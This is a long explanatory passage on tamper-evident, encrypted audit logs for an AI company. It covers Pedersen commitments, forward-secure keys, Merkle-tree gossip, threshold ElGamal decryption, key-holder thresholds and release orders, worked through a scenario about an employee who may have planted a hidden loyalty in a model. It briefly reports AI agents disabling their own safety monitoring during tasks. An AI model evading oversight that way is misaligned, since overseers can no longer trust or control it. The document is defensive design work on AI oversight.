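C = g^m × h^r, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime

The number m is the data, and r is a random number that serves as the salt. Both g and h are public, but nobody must be able to work out which power of g equals h. In a toy version, the prime is 23, g is 2 and h is 3. To commit to 5 with the random number 7, Larkmoor computes 2^5 × 3^7 = 69,984, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. But 2^4 × 3^3 = 432 also leaves 18, so the same commitment could hide a 4. Each value of m from 0 to 10 has exactly one r in the same range that produces 18, so someone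 who sees the 18 learns nothing about m, however much computing power they have. Cryptographers call this *perfect hiding*.

In exchange, Pedersen commitments bind less securely. Someone who knows which power of g equals h can open a commitment as any number they like. That power is easy to find in the toy example, because 2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3. With numbers of realistic size, no ordinary computer can find it, but a large quantum computer could. Larkmoor could then open old commitments as false numbers, though the original secrets would stay hidden. Larkmoor also must not choose h by raising g to a power it knows. The usual precaution is to derive h from a public phrase by a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat.

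Another advantage of Pedersen commitments is that multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. If Larkmoor uses them to commit to the length of each output, an auditor can multiply all 2 million commitments and ask the company to open only the product, which reveals the total length for the quarter but not the length of any one output. The same property makes it easier to prove other facts about committed contents. Salted hashes are faster and simpler for prompts and other text, so Larkmoor uses Pedersen commitments only for numbers that someone will want to add up.

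### Keys that the server erases

Voss sent her request at 23:42, and Larkmoor published the next root at midnight. During those 18 minutes, anyone who controlled the server could have rewritten the entry and computed a new tree without contradicting any published root. *Forward-secure logging* protects entries during such gaps by giving each entry its own key, which the server destroys immediately after use.

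In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked this out for devices that an attacker might capture, such as an electronic wallet that contacts its bank only now and then. The device and a trusted machine start with the same secret key, A_0. When the device writes entry j, it does the following:

1. It encrypts the entry under a key derived from A_j and from the type of entry.
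2. It adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain.
3. It uses A_j to compute an authentication tag on the latest value in the chain. A tag resembles a signature, but the same secret key both makes it and checks it.
4. It hashes A_j to get A_{j+1}, and erases A_j.

An intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds only A_101. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys to read the first 100 entries or forge replacements. The intruder can delete those entries, but the trusted machine can recompute every key from A_0 and will detect the gap at the next contact. Bellare and Yee (2001), whose work also dates back to 1998, treat this property, called forward security, more generally. They build forward-secure generators of random-looking keys and apply tags made with those keys to access logs that must survive a break-in.

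This works better against an intruder than against a dishonest company, because anyone who holds A_0 can forge tags as well as check them. If Larkmoor keeps A_0, it can alter its earlier log entries. If the auditor keeps it, the auditor could invent an entry that incriminates Voss. Forward-secure signatures avoid the problem because the key used to check a signature cannot be used to create one.

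*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes a truncation attack on an earlier system that stored its tags unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder could delete the most recent entries and put back an older tag, and the shortened log would look complete. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts its stored tags. The paper also reports that under heavy load other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries, while Nitro lost almost none.

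Those systems record the requests that programs make to a computer's operating system, which can arrive extremely fast. Larkmoor gets one entry every four seconds on average, so overload is a smaller risk. Still, an entry that the server drops before hashing leaves no gap for an auditor to find. The safest rule is for the server to save the entry before returning the model's output, so that a logging failure also blocks the output. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) implements and measures a step of this kind, in which a system confirms that it has durably saved an AI policy decision.

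### What the tree costs and what else it can prove

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can be trusted until somebody captures it. Crosby and Wallach assume that it may be untrustworthy from the start, and they require it to respond to challenges from outside. Their assumption is closer to the one an auditor at Larkmoor has to make.

They tested their tree on 4 million events from the servers of a university department, replayed twenty times to make 80 million. One processor core added 1,750 events a second. Signing a new root after every event took 83% of the processing time, and they estimated that the rate would rise to 10,500 if other machines did the signing. Even at 1,750 events a second, adding Larkmoor's events for the whole quarter would take 19 minutes. The program produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, which it held in memory, but only 32 a second for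 events scattered across the disk. At the slower rate, an auditor would still get proofs for a few hundred entries in seconds. The tree took up 13.6 GB on top of the 14 GB of events, or about 170 bytes per event, which is little compared with an entry that contains a long prompt and 400 training examples. The prototype used a hash function, SHA-1, that researchers have since broken, so a new system would need a stronger one and slightly larger proofs.

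Crosby and Wallach also show how to prove that a list of entries is complete. Suppose the server marks every entry made with a model that had no refusal training. It also marks each pair that contains a marked entry, and so on up to the root. The hashes cover the marks. When the auditor asks for all such entries, Larkmoor opens every marked branch and supplies only a hash and an empty mark for each other branch. The auditor checks that every marked branch is open, so Larkmoor can't leave Voss's request out of the list. The auditor doesn't see the unmarked entries.

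The same method lets Larkmoor delete old entries when the two years are up and prove that none of them was marked "keep". In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98% of the entries and could discard 95% of the tree with them. Both kinds of proof work only if the server marked the entries correctly when it wrote them.

### Two logs for two auditors

Suppose Larkmoor keeps two trees. It gives a regulator the true one, and gives its audit firm one in which a harmless request replaces Voss's. In the four-entry example, the harmless request might hash to 59, so the firm would hold the root 84 while the regulator held 63. Every inclusion and consistency proof that either of them requested would be valid, because each tree is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show its auditors different trees, but they leave the remedy out of their specification.

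The auditors can detect this by comparing roots. Larkmoor's server signs each root together with the number of entries. If the firm and the regulator hold different signed roots for a log of four entries, they have proof that Larkmoor showed them different logs, and anyone with its public key can confirm it. Larkmoor can't credibly claim that either of them invented the evidence, since neither can forge its signature. If the two logs have different lengths, the auditors ask Larkmoor for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce if the logs differ in any entry they should share.

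Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors share signed roots with each other, a practice engineers call gossip, or that the operator publish each root where all auditors will see it. Not every auditor has to check every root, as long as at least one honest auditor checks each one. Comparing roots won't reveal changes to the log if everyone who holds a root is working with the company.

Some recent designs for AI logs do not go this far. *Right to History* (2026) applies Merkle-tree logging to records of what AI agents do on a computer, but a tree alone does not prevent the log's operator from keeping a second one. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes its design as local evidence because it has no gossip or outside witnesses. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that when an organization runs the log of its own activity, everyone must still trust that organization.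 It proposes anchoring the fingerprints in a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain together, but says independent timestamps or public logs could serve the same purpose.

Larkmoor has less need for a blockchain because it already deals with several outsiders who have different interests. Every hour its server sends the signed root and the number of entries to the audit firm and to the five key holders, who compare them once a week. The university's computer security group also posts the root on its website, but leaves out the number of entries so that rivals cannot follow the hourly counts.

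Larkmoor could also trade roots with another AI company, with each recording the other's in its own log. Larkmoor would then also need that company's help to rewrite an old entry undetected, and the other company would receive only 32 bytes an hour. Schneier and Kelsey proposed this kind of cross-linking for networks of devices.

### Intact, but not necessarily true or complete

A commitment proves that an entry has not changed since the server committed to it, but not that the entry was true or that the server recorded every use. Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), a post to a cryptography mailing list, quotes a message in which Kelsey conceded that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written."

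If Voss lied about her purpose on 9 March, the tree preserves the lie. That record is still somewhat useful, because she cannot replace the lie with a more convincing one after she learns what the auditor suspects.

Missing entries are harder to deal with. Crosby and Wallach trust whoever submits an event to submit it properly and then check that it went in. That works when the person wants a record, as a bank customer who has just made a payment does. Voss may not want one, so her own software must not be responsible for submitting the entry. AI agents might interfere too. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks. Whatever writes the log must therefore be separate from the people and AI systems it records. At Larkmoor, requests reach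 the model only through a logging server with its own administrators, and neither Voss's team nor any agent working for it can change that server's code.

Voss could still copy the model to another machine and use it there. The log for that night would pass every test in this section of the audit, because nothing in it would be false. To find the missing session, the auditor needs records that someone else keeps, such as the data center's meter of processor use or the network's record of large file transfers. If the processors ran at full load for nine hours on a night with thirty logged requests, someone should explain why. But training runs and safety tests also use processors, and a model can write 400 examples in a few minutes, so a session as small as Voss's could easily go unnoticed on the meter. The transfer of the model, which might be hundreds of gigabytes, would be easier to spot.

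## Encrypting entries and dividing the key

A Merkle tree shows whether anyone has changed Voss's entry, but it does not control who can read it. Larkmoor controls access by encrypting entries and dividing the key among five holders, any three of whom can together open an entry for the auditor. Requiring too many holders means that one accident can make the log permanently unreadable, while requiring too few lets someone use it to spy on the people it records.

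### One key per entry

Public-key encryption is slow and handles only short pieces of data, so engineers combine it with *symmetric encryption*, in which a single secret key both encrypts and decrypts. Symmetric encryption is fast and works on text of any length. When Voss's request arrives, the server does the following:

1. It picks a random 32-byte key for this entry alone.
2. It encrypts the entry and its salts with that key.
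3. It encrypts the entry key under a public key whose private half the five key holders share between them. Engineers call the result a *wrapped key*.
4. It stores the encrypted entry and the wrapped key, then erases the readable entry and the entry key from its memory.

To open the entry later, the key holders only have to help unwrap the 32-byte entry key. They never handle the text, and the key the auditor receives opens nothing else in the log. The server can also use several keys within one entry. At Larkmoor, pasted customer conversations get their own key, so the auditor can read Voss's request without reading the diagnosis. The server encrypts the fields the auditor sees routinely, such as the exemption number, under the auditor's public key.

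This protects an entry only after the server finishes step 4. Someone who took over the server on 10 March could read every request from then on, but not the one Voss sent the night before.

Larkmoor creates three new public keys each quarter, one each for ordinary entries, customers' material and requests from its own legal department. Anyone who steals three shares of a private key can read only one category of entries from one quarter, rather than the whole log. The holders can also erase an old quarter's shares without affecting later ones. Legal requests have their own key so that a second retired judge can replace the general counsel, a key holder who should have no say in opening her own staff's entries. Someone who holds shares in all three categories has 24 after two years, which take up less than a kilobyte.

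ElectionGuard, a set of open-source tools for elections whose results anyone can check, offers a precedent. In version 2.1, the key holders generate three sets of keys for different uses.

### Splitting the private key

The earlier secret-sharing example hid the number 7 as the starting height of a straight line, so that any two of three people could find it. A three-of-five scheme uses a parabola instead, because many parabolas pass through any two points but only one passes through three. Shamir (1979) published this method in *How to Share a Secret*, and it works for any number of people and any threshold.

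Suppose the private key is again 7 and the curve is 7 + t + t². In a real scheme, the coefficients of t and t² would be large random numbers, but here both are 1. We keep only remainders, this time after division by 11.

| Key holder | Position t | 7 + t + t² | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General counsel | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Board committee chair | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Retired judge | 3 | 19 | 8 |
| Privacy organization | 4 | 27 | 5 |
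| University group | 5 | 37 | 4 |

To recover the key, you multiply each share by a number that depends only on which positions take part, and add up the results. ElectionGuard's *Verifiable Decryption* defines the multiplier for the holder at position i as the product of the other participants' positions j, divided by the product of the differences j − i. If the judge, the privacy organization and the university take part, the judge's multiplier is (4 × 5) / (1 × 2) = 10. The privacy organization's is (3 × 5) / (−1 × 1) = −15, which counts as 7 because the two differ by a multiple of 11. The university's is (3 × 4) / (−2 × −1) = 6. The sum is 10 × 8 + 7 × 5 + 6 × 4 = 139, and the key is 7, the remainder when 139 is divided by 11.

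If the judge and the privacy organization try this alone, they get 10 × 8 + 7 × 5 = 115, which leaves 5 when divided by 11. They know the key is 5 plus 6 times the university's share, again reduced to its remainder. But as that share runs from 0 to 10, the key takes every value from 0 to 10 exactly once, so they have learned nothing about it.

Physical locks can do the same job, but they are impractical. Shamir cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

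Shamir also points out that some people can hold more shares than others. In his example, a company's president holds three and can sign checks alone. That would defeat the purpose of a log meant to catch senior people, so no Larkmoor key holder has more than one share of any key.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

If three holders sent their shares to the auditor, the auditor could rebuild the private key and read every entry under it. Threshold decryption avoids this. As UPF's *Secret sharing* explains, each holder partly decrypts the message with one share, and nobody reconstructs the key. The most common version uses ElGamal encryption, which works like this:

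- Public key: y = g^x
- Wrapped key: u = g^r and c = m × y^r
- Decryption: m = c / u^x

Here m is the entry key, x is the private key and r is a new random number that the server picks for each entry. Every result is the remainder after division by a large prime. Decryption works because u^x and y^r both equal g^(r × x).

We can reuse the toy prime 23 and g = 2 from the Pedersen commitment. Modulo 23, the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, which is why the shares used remainders after division by 11. With x = 7, the public key is 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23. To wrap the entry key 9 with r = 3, the server computes u = 2^3 = 8. The remainder of 13^3 is 12, so c is the remainder of 9 × 12 = 108, which is 16. The log stores the pair (8, 16).

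Each participating holder raises 8 to the power of their share. The judge's 8^8 leaves 4, the privacy organization's 8^5 leaves 16, and the university's 8^4 leaves 2. The auditor combines these *partial decryptions* using the same multipliers as before, but as exponents, so 4^10 × 16^7 × 2^6 leaves 12. Dividing 16 by 12 gives 9, because 9 × 12 leaves 16. This 9 is the entry key, which the auditor has recovered without anyone computing the 7.

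The holders send their results encrypted for the auditor, since anyone who collected three of them could do the same calculation.

If a careless or hostile holder sends a wrong number, the auditor gets a useless key and can't tell which holder is responsible. Das, Ren and Yang describe the usual remedy in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*. Each holder has a public value g^s, where s is that holder's share. With each partial decryption d = u^s, the holder sends a short zero-knowledge proof that the same s produced both g^s and d. In ElectionGuard's version, the holder picks a random number k and computes a = g^k and b = u^k. A hash of these and the other public numbers gives a challenge e, and the holder answers with v = k + e × s. The auditor checks that g^v = a × (g^s)^e and that u^v = b × d^e. A holder who used a different share for d cannot feasibly pass both checks.

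Older security proofs for threshold ElGamal assume that an attacker decides at the start which holders to corrupt. Someone who wants Larkmoor's log would more likely approach one holder, see what that yields and then pick the next. Das and colleagues add extra terms to the partial decryptions and prove that the resulting scheme withstands this kind of attacker, with comparable efficiency. They did not find an attack on the older scheme, so the practical gain may be small.

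### Swapped entries

Plain ElGamal is *malleable*, a weakness that matters more for a log. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, defines this as letting someone turn one encrypted message into another with related content, possibly without learning what either contains. For example, anyone can multiply the 8 in our wrapped key by g and the 16 by the public key. This gives (16, 1), which looks unrelated to (8, 16) but also decrypts to 9.

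Suppose a manager at Larkmoor wants to read an employee's entry about a custody dispute. He disguises the entry's wrapped key in this way and substitutes it for the wrapped key of an entry named in a release order. The key holders find the order valid and unwrap the wrong key.

*Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (Shoup and Gennaro, 2001) describes how to prevent this with a label that nobody can separate from the encrypted message. In the paper's wiretap example, the label contains the names of the two people talking and the time, and the key holders decrypt only if a court order covers those people and that time. The server computes a proof that it knows r and includes the label in the hash used for the proof, so the proof fails if someone changes the label. The manager can't make a new proof for his disguised version because he doesn't know its r.

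A single key holder could use a simpler method: decrypt the message, compare it with the label and release it only if they matched. Shoup and Gennaro point out that with several holders, a corrupt one would see the result before anyone checked. Each holder therefore has to check the label before contributing to the decryption.

Anyone who handles the wrapped key can read its label, so Larkmoor puts only the entry's number and category in it. The label can also hold the audit firm's public key, so the holders know to encrypt their contributions only for that firm.

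### Making the key together

Whoever creates the private key and hands out the shares could keep a copy. Pedersen, in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, showed how the holders can create it themselves, so that no such person exists. Engineers call this *distributed key generation*:

1. Each holder picks a secret number. Suppose the five numbers are 2, 5, 10, 4 and 8.
2. Each holder draws a random curve that starts at their own number, and privately sends every other holder one point on it.
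3. Each holder publishes g raised to the power of every number that defines their curve, so the others can check that the points they received lie on it.
4. Each holder adds up the five points they now have, including one from their own curve. The sum is that holder's share of the private key.

The private key is the sum of the five secret numbers, 29, which leaves 7 after division by 11, but nobody ever adds them up. Anyone can get the public key by multiplying the published powers 2^2, 2^5, 2^10, 2^4 and 2^8, which leaves 13, as before.

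In *REACTIVE*, a study of the people who hold keys in elections, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira show how dividing a key can fail if too many holders are dishonest. In their example, decryption is supposed to require all three holders. The last to publish waits for the others, chooses a private key for the whole group, and divides the matching public key by the values already published. He then publishes the result as his own contribution. He doesn't know the secret number behind it, but he can invent values that pass the one honest holder's checks, and he can then decrypt everything alone.

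Pedersen's method is safe from this as long as enough honest holders check their points (three in a three-of-five scheme). Benaloh and colleagues found that a published security proof had overlooked this condition. The usual fix is for each holder to prove that they know their secret number, or to commit to their values before anyone publishes theirs.

The holders must also check that Larkmoor's server uses the key they made, because the company could substitute its own. At the start of each quarter, each holder hashes the public key and compares the result with the log's first entry.

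### New shares and new holders

If one key protects two years of entries, a thief has two years to collect three shares. The holders can shorten that time by replacing their shares without changing the private key, as Shamir noted in 1979. They create a curve that starts at zero and add its points to their shares. If the curve is 2t + 2t², the shares 9, 2, 8, 5 and 4 become 2, 3, 10, 1 and 9. The judge, the privacy organization and the university now get 10 × 10 + 7 × 1 + 6 × 9 = 161, which still leaves 7 when divided by 11.

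Suppose a thief copied the judge's old share, 8, and later steals the other two holders' new shares. The calculation gives 10 × 8 + 7 × 1 + 6 × 9 = 141, which leaves 9, the wrong key. The public key stays the same, so the server doesn't have to re-encrypt anything. In practice, each holder contributes a zero curve, so nobody knows all the changes. Refreshing protects the log only if the holders erase their old shares, since three old shares from the same round still reveal the key.

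The same technique can remove a holder. If the judge retires for good, the other four refresh their shares without him, and his old share no longer works with theirs. They can then compute a point on the new curve for his successor without showing each other their shares. Benaloh and colleagues describe these steps for groups of machines, but the steps would work for people too. An older ElectionGuard specification is simpler and requires a complete new set of keys if even one holder changes. That suits a short election, but Larkmoor would still need the old keys to open old entries.

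### How many holders it should take

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when a release order arrives, and that these chances are independent. A three-of-three scheme works only if all three can act, which has a probability of 0.95^3, or 85.7%. For three-of-five, we add the chances that exactly three, four or five holders are available:

10 × 0.95^3 × 0.05^2 + 5 × 0.95^4 × 0.05 + 0.95^5 = 99.88%

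The same formula gives the probability that enough holders are corrupt to open entries on their own. If each holder has a 5% chance of being corruptible, we swap 0.95 and 0.05.

| Scheme | Able to act | Corrupt quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 85.7% | 0.0125% |
| Three of five | 99.88% | 0.116% |
| Four of five | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| Four of seven | 99.98% | 0.019% |

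Four-of-five beats three-of-three in both columns, so it is the better choice for anyone who can find two more suitable people. Larkmoor still prefers three-of-five to four-of-five, because a threshold of four would let the two holders with ties to the company block a release order. Four-of-seven would be better still, but Larkmoor would have to find two more outsiders willing to do the work.

### An election that nobody could count

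The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who invented these methods, chose three-of-three for its 2025 election. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that members voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers, using Helios, an open-source voting system that encrypts each ballot. Three members each held part of the key, and all three had to contribute before anyone could see the result. The IACR wanted to prevent any two of them from secretly counting the votes or reading individual ballots.

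Two of them uploaded their contributions, but the third had irretrievably lost his key. Schneier (2025) identifies him as Moti Yung in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Yung is an eminent cryptographer who helped devise the method of refreshing shares in 1991, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the loss. The IACR voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voter list. It lowered the threshold to two of three and promised clearer written procedures for key holders. Yung resigned as a key holder, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

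heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. By the figures in the table, the new threshold cuts the chance of a lockout from 14.3% to 0.7% but makes a corrupt quorum 58 times more likely. Any two holders can now do what the original design was meant to prevent. For an election, that seems a reasonable trade, though five holders would have been better.

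Benaloh and colleagues explain that in the original Helios design, each holder makes an ordinary key pair and the system multiplies the public keys together. One advantage is that the code takes about a dozen lines, so a knowledgeable holder can read it on the spot. However, they warn that this design is even more fragile than a single key, because losing any one of the private keys stops the count. They describe a simple repair in which three holders sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each then has two of the three keys, so any two holders have all three.

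Unlike the IACR, which could ask its members to vote again, Larkmoor can't replace lost entries by asking Voss to repeat what she did on 9 March. If its key holders lose three shares, every entry encrypted under that key becomes permanently unreadable. Larkmoor therefore has its holders open a harmless test entry every month to check that they all still have their shares. If one holder has lost a share, the other four can issue a new one before too many are lost.

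### When one person picks the holders

The percentages in the table depend on the holders being independent. Suppose Larkmoor's chief executive appoints all five, and there is a 5% chance that she is corrupt and picks people who will do as she asks. The chance of a corrupt quorum is then at least 5%, which is 43 times the figure in the table. Adding more holders doesn't bring it below 5% if she appoints them too.

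Larkmoor's arrangement is better, but still weaker than it looks in the table. If corrupt leaders control the general counsel and the board chair, they need only one of the three outsiders. If each outsider has a 5% chance of being corruptible, the chance that at least one is corruptible is 14.3%. Audits exist mainly for the case of corrupt leaders, so 14.3% is a better guide than 0.116%. The chance that those leaders could block a release order is also 14.3%.

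Organizations often let one person choose the key holders without much thought. According to minutes of the June board meeting (IACR, 2025), the IACR's president, Abdalla, was setting up the election committee, whose three members would hold the keys. He later took over Yung's role. Nothing suggests that anyone at the IACR misused a key, but a company guarding against its own leaders should not copy this arrangement.

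Key holders can also lose their independence when someone else supplies or stores their equipment. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, where ordinary citizens held the keys to 113 ballots, using devices and software that others had given them. The election administrator kept the devices in safes, with backup copies of the keys on thumb drives beside them, so the keys' security depended more on the administrator than on the citizens. Benaloh and colleagues think organizers are tempted to keep copies because people will blame the organizer if a volunteer loses a key.

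Larkmoor would face the same temptation. If it gave all five holders the same laptop and program, one malicious update could send Larkmoor every share of the key. Its outside holders therefore buy their own devices, and the university group writes its own decryption program instead of using the company's. Using different equipment doesn't prevent three holders from secretly agreeing to decrypt an entry.

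Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing human key holders with sealed hardware that signs a record of everything it decrypts. The machines would decrypt whatever an administrator submitted, and observers would check the records afterwards. This may be enough for an election, because everyone knows in advance which totals the machines should decrypt. But Larkmoor needs someone to judge whether a release order is valid before anyone decrypts the entry. Its key holders could still keep their shares in such hardware, and the signed record would make secret decryption harder.

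### Proving that an entry will open

A dishonest server could wrap the wrong key for Voss's entry. Nobody would notice until the key holders had approved a release order and the auditor had decrypted the entry into gibberish. Test openings are unlikely to catch this, because if the holders opened 100 of the quarter's 2 million entries at random, they would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of choosing hers.

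With *verifiable encryption*, the server writes the entry along with a proof that the holders will be able to open it. Shoup and Gennaro mention combining this with a divided key so that a group can later recover a digital signature that someone has encrypted for it.

To make such a proof possible, the server's commitment in the Merkle tree covers the encrypted entry and g^k, where k is the entry key. Together these fix the text, because a given key turns a given encrypted entry into only one text. The server then has to prove that the holders can recover k. In our toy numbers, k is 9 and g^k is 2^9, which leaves 6. One round of the proof goes like this:

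1. The server picks a random number, say 4, and publishes 2^4 = 16. It also adds 4 to the entry key, which gives 13 and leaves 2 after division by 11.
2. It encrypts the 4 and the 2 separately under the key holders' public key, and publishes both results.
3. A coin toss decides which of the two the server must reveal, along with the random number it used to encrypt it.
4. If the server reveals the 4, the checker confirms that 2^4 is 16. If it reveals the 2, the checker confirms that 2^2 equals 16 × 6, which leaves 4. In either case, the checker repeats the encryption to see that it gives the published result.

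Someone who sees only the 4 or only the 2 learns nothing about the entry key. If the holders later need the key, they decrypt the number that stayed hidden and use it with the one the server revealed to calculate 2 − 4 = −2, which counts as 9. A server that had encrypted a wrong number would have at least an even chance of being caught in each round.

In practice, the server runs many rounds at once and takes the coin tosses from a hash of everything it has published, so no checker has to be present. A cheating server could retry until the tosses favored it, but with 128 rounds that would take around 10^38 attempts. The proof adds roughly 30 KB to each entry, or 60 GB a quarter. The auditor's program can check each proof on Larkmoor's premises before the server returns the model's output.

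This proof does not cover the salted hashes of the separate fields. To prove that the encrypted text also matches those hashes, the server would need a zero-knowledge proof about the encryption and the hash function, which takes far more computing. Larkmoor could reserve that proof for entries made with models that lack refusal training, such as Voss's. For the rest, the auditor compares the text with the hashes when an entry is opened, and a mismatch would show that the server had cheated.

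### Erasing an entry by destroying its key

Large systems copy data to so many backups that nobody can be sure of deleting every one. With per-entry keys, Larkmoor can instead destroy every copy of an entry's wrapped key, which makes the encrypted text in the backups useless. Wrapped keys are small enough that Larkmoor can keep them in a separate store, with only a few copies to track.

If the customer asks Larkmoor to erase the diagnosis, Larkmoor deletes the wrapped key for the pasted conversation. This also makes the salt unreadable, because the server encrypted it under the same key. The commitment stays in the tree, and the auditor can still open Voss's request and see that she pasted something in. Larkmoor also has to delete the proof that the entry would open, because the proof contains 128 encrypted copies of the entry key. It keeps only a note that the proof passed.

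Anyone who can order an erasure can destroy evidence, so each erasure gets its own log entry with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. An erasure must wait while a release order for the same entry is pending.

When every entry from a quarter has reached the two-year limit, the holders erase their shares of that quarter's keys. Once three of the five have done so, the other two can't decrypt the entries. But no holder can prove that they kept no copy. Sealed hardware could sign a statement that it had erased its share, but the statement would be only as trustworthy as the hardware.

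### Ciphertexts that outlast their encryption

A thief who takes the encrypted log and its wrapped keys today can store them until a large quantum computer exists, and destroying keys later does not affect those copies. Such a computer could compute the private key from the public key without the key holders' help. It could also find k from the g^k in the proof. The entries' symmetric encryption would probably remain secure, because the best known quantum attack on a 256-bit key takes about 2^128 steps.

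Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, so it makes sense to ask how long each secret has to last. Voss's page of code may be worthless to rivals in three years, but the customer might want the diagnosis kept secret for another fifty.

Cryptographers have developed public-key encryption that they expect to resist quantum computers, mostly using mathematical structures called lattices. Versions that work with a divided key are less mature. Das and colleagues mention one lattice-based scheme for threshold decryption. *TALUS* (2026) presents a threshold version of a standard lattice-based signature, in which the holders create the key without a trusted dealer. A group could use it to sign decisions, but not to decrypt entries.

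Larkmoor can get a similar result with ordinary lattice-based encryption. The server splits an entry's key into five shares by Shamir's method and encrypts each share under a different holder's public key. Three holders decrypt their shares and send them to the auditor, who rebuilds the key to that one entry. With ML-KEM-768, a common standard, the five encrypted shares take up about 5.4 KB. However, a new holder can't read old shares until somebody re-encrypts them, entry by entry.

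During the transition, it is safest to require two keys for each text, one wrapped with ElGamal and one split under the lattice-based keys, so that a thief has to break both. But the proof above covers only the ElGamal key, and a dishonest server could corrupt the other without anyone noticing. Larkmoor therefore adds the lattice-based layer only to customers' pasted material, which has to stay secret longest. It leaves the layer off Voss's own words because losing a key to them would do more harm than an eventual leak.

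## Opening entries under a warrant or a board vote

In April, the audit firm's software works through the previous quarter's log and flags entry 1,506,318 as a "possible hidden loyalty". The auditor can see that someone with the pseudonym "person 31" used a model that had no refusal training, under Exemption 12, between 23:00 and midnight on 9 March. To learn whether person 31 was planting a hidden loyalty or studying one, the auditor has to read the entry, and the key holders will not help until they receive a release order.

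### From request to closure

Larkmoor's contract with the audit firm sets out the procedure:

1. The auditor writes a request that identifies the entries, the rule that someone may have broken, and the reason the routine fields can't settle the question.
2. The auditor proposes a scope: which fields to open, who may read them and for how long.
3. A board committee or a judge approves the request, narrows it or refuses it.
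4. The university group publishes a commitment to the order, with the date.
5. Each key holder checks the signatures on the order, checks that the published commitment matches it, and compares the order with the label on the wrapped key. If everything agrees, the holder sends the auditor a partial decryption.
6. The auditor combines three of these, decrypts the entry and checks the text against the Merkle tree.
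7. Larkmoor notifies the people whose words the auditor has read.
8. The auditor reports the findings and deletes the text and the entry key. The university group publishes the closing date.

Step 4 has to come before step 5, because holders who may publish an order afterwards may also forget to.

The police usually keep the data after a search. e-Discovery Team's *Examining a Leaked Criminal Warrant for Apple iCloud Data* (2022) describes a warrant that gave the government 120 days to search a customer's records, unless the court extended the time. The government would then seal and preserve everything Apple had handed over, so that it could later show the evidence was authentic. Larkmoor's auditor can delete the text because the encrypted original stays in the log and the tree still fixes its contents. If a court needs the evidence again, the holders can open the same entry under a new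 order. If a case will run past the two-year limit, they must transfer the entry to a newer key before then.

### Release order 7

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Decided by | Independent board committee, three votes to none, 16 April |
| Rule in question | Nobody may use an exemption to put a hidden loyalty into a model that Larkmoor will release |
| Entries | 1,506,318 (the request) and 1,506,102 (the approval it points to) |
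| Fields to open | User, role, exact time, authority, hashes of saved files, prompt and output |
| Stays closed | Any customer material pasted into the prompt |
| Readers | Two named auditors, on a computer with no network connection |
| Deadlines | Key holders act by 30 April. Reading ends 30 days after delivery |
| Notice | To the user within 60 days of delivery. The committee may extend this once, by 60 days |
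| Public record | Order number, date, "board vote", number of entries, and a commitment to the rest |

The order doesn't name Dana Voss, because nobody who voted on it knew who person 31 was. Not knowing the name makes it harder for committee members to protect a friend, but it also means a member related to person 31 can't know to step aside. Larkmoor's server therefore gives the user field its own key. Under a standing order that covers only this field, an outside arbitrator learns the name before each vote and takes over the decision if a committee member has a tie to that person. The committee's chair is also a key holder, so she votes on order 7 and leaves the decryption to the other four key holders.

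Person 31 made similar requests on ten other nights, and those entries stay closed under order 7. If the first entry suggests abuse, the auditor can ask to open the others, and the committee will have better evidence for its decision.

Sometimes an auditor can't say in advance which entries matter. Suppose someone altered the training data for Larkmoor's next model on three nights, and the auditor wants to know who was using a model without refusal training on all three. Opening the user field for everyone active on those nights would expose dozens of innocent people. Police searches of phone records have the same problem on a larger scale. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) discusses an FBI request that swept in about 149,999 bystanders. It proposes comparing the sets of records while they are still encrypted and revealing only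 the identifiers that appear in every set. If all three nights fall within one quarter, the auditor can find the pseudonym that appears on each of them and ask Larkmoor for that one name. Pseudonyms don't match across quarters, so if the nights fall in different quarters, Larkmoor would need a protocol like Segal's.

Keys can also limit a search by date. The scheme in *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* lets an investigator search only the records from an authorized period, so an order for one week in March gives no access to records from April.

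### A judge or a board

A private audit firm can't apply for a search warrant. *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, 2026) describes the US federal procedure. A prosecutor typically fills in the application and a proposed warrant, and an agent swears that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A magistrate judge questions the agent under oath, then accepts, rejects or changes the request. Since an auditor would first have to persuade a prosecutor, and breaking Larkmoor's rules on exemptions may not be a crime, most release orders will have to come from the board.

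The main advantage of a warrant is that a judge has no stake in Larkmoor. Directors want to avoid scandal, and they may owe their seats to the executives under suspicion. A board could also misuse release orders to read the requests of an employee who had complained about the company, whereas a judge would ask what crime the employee was suspected of.

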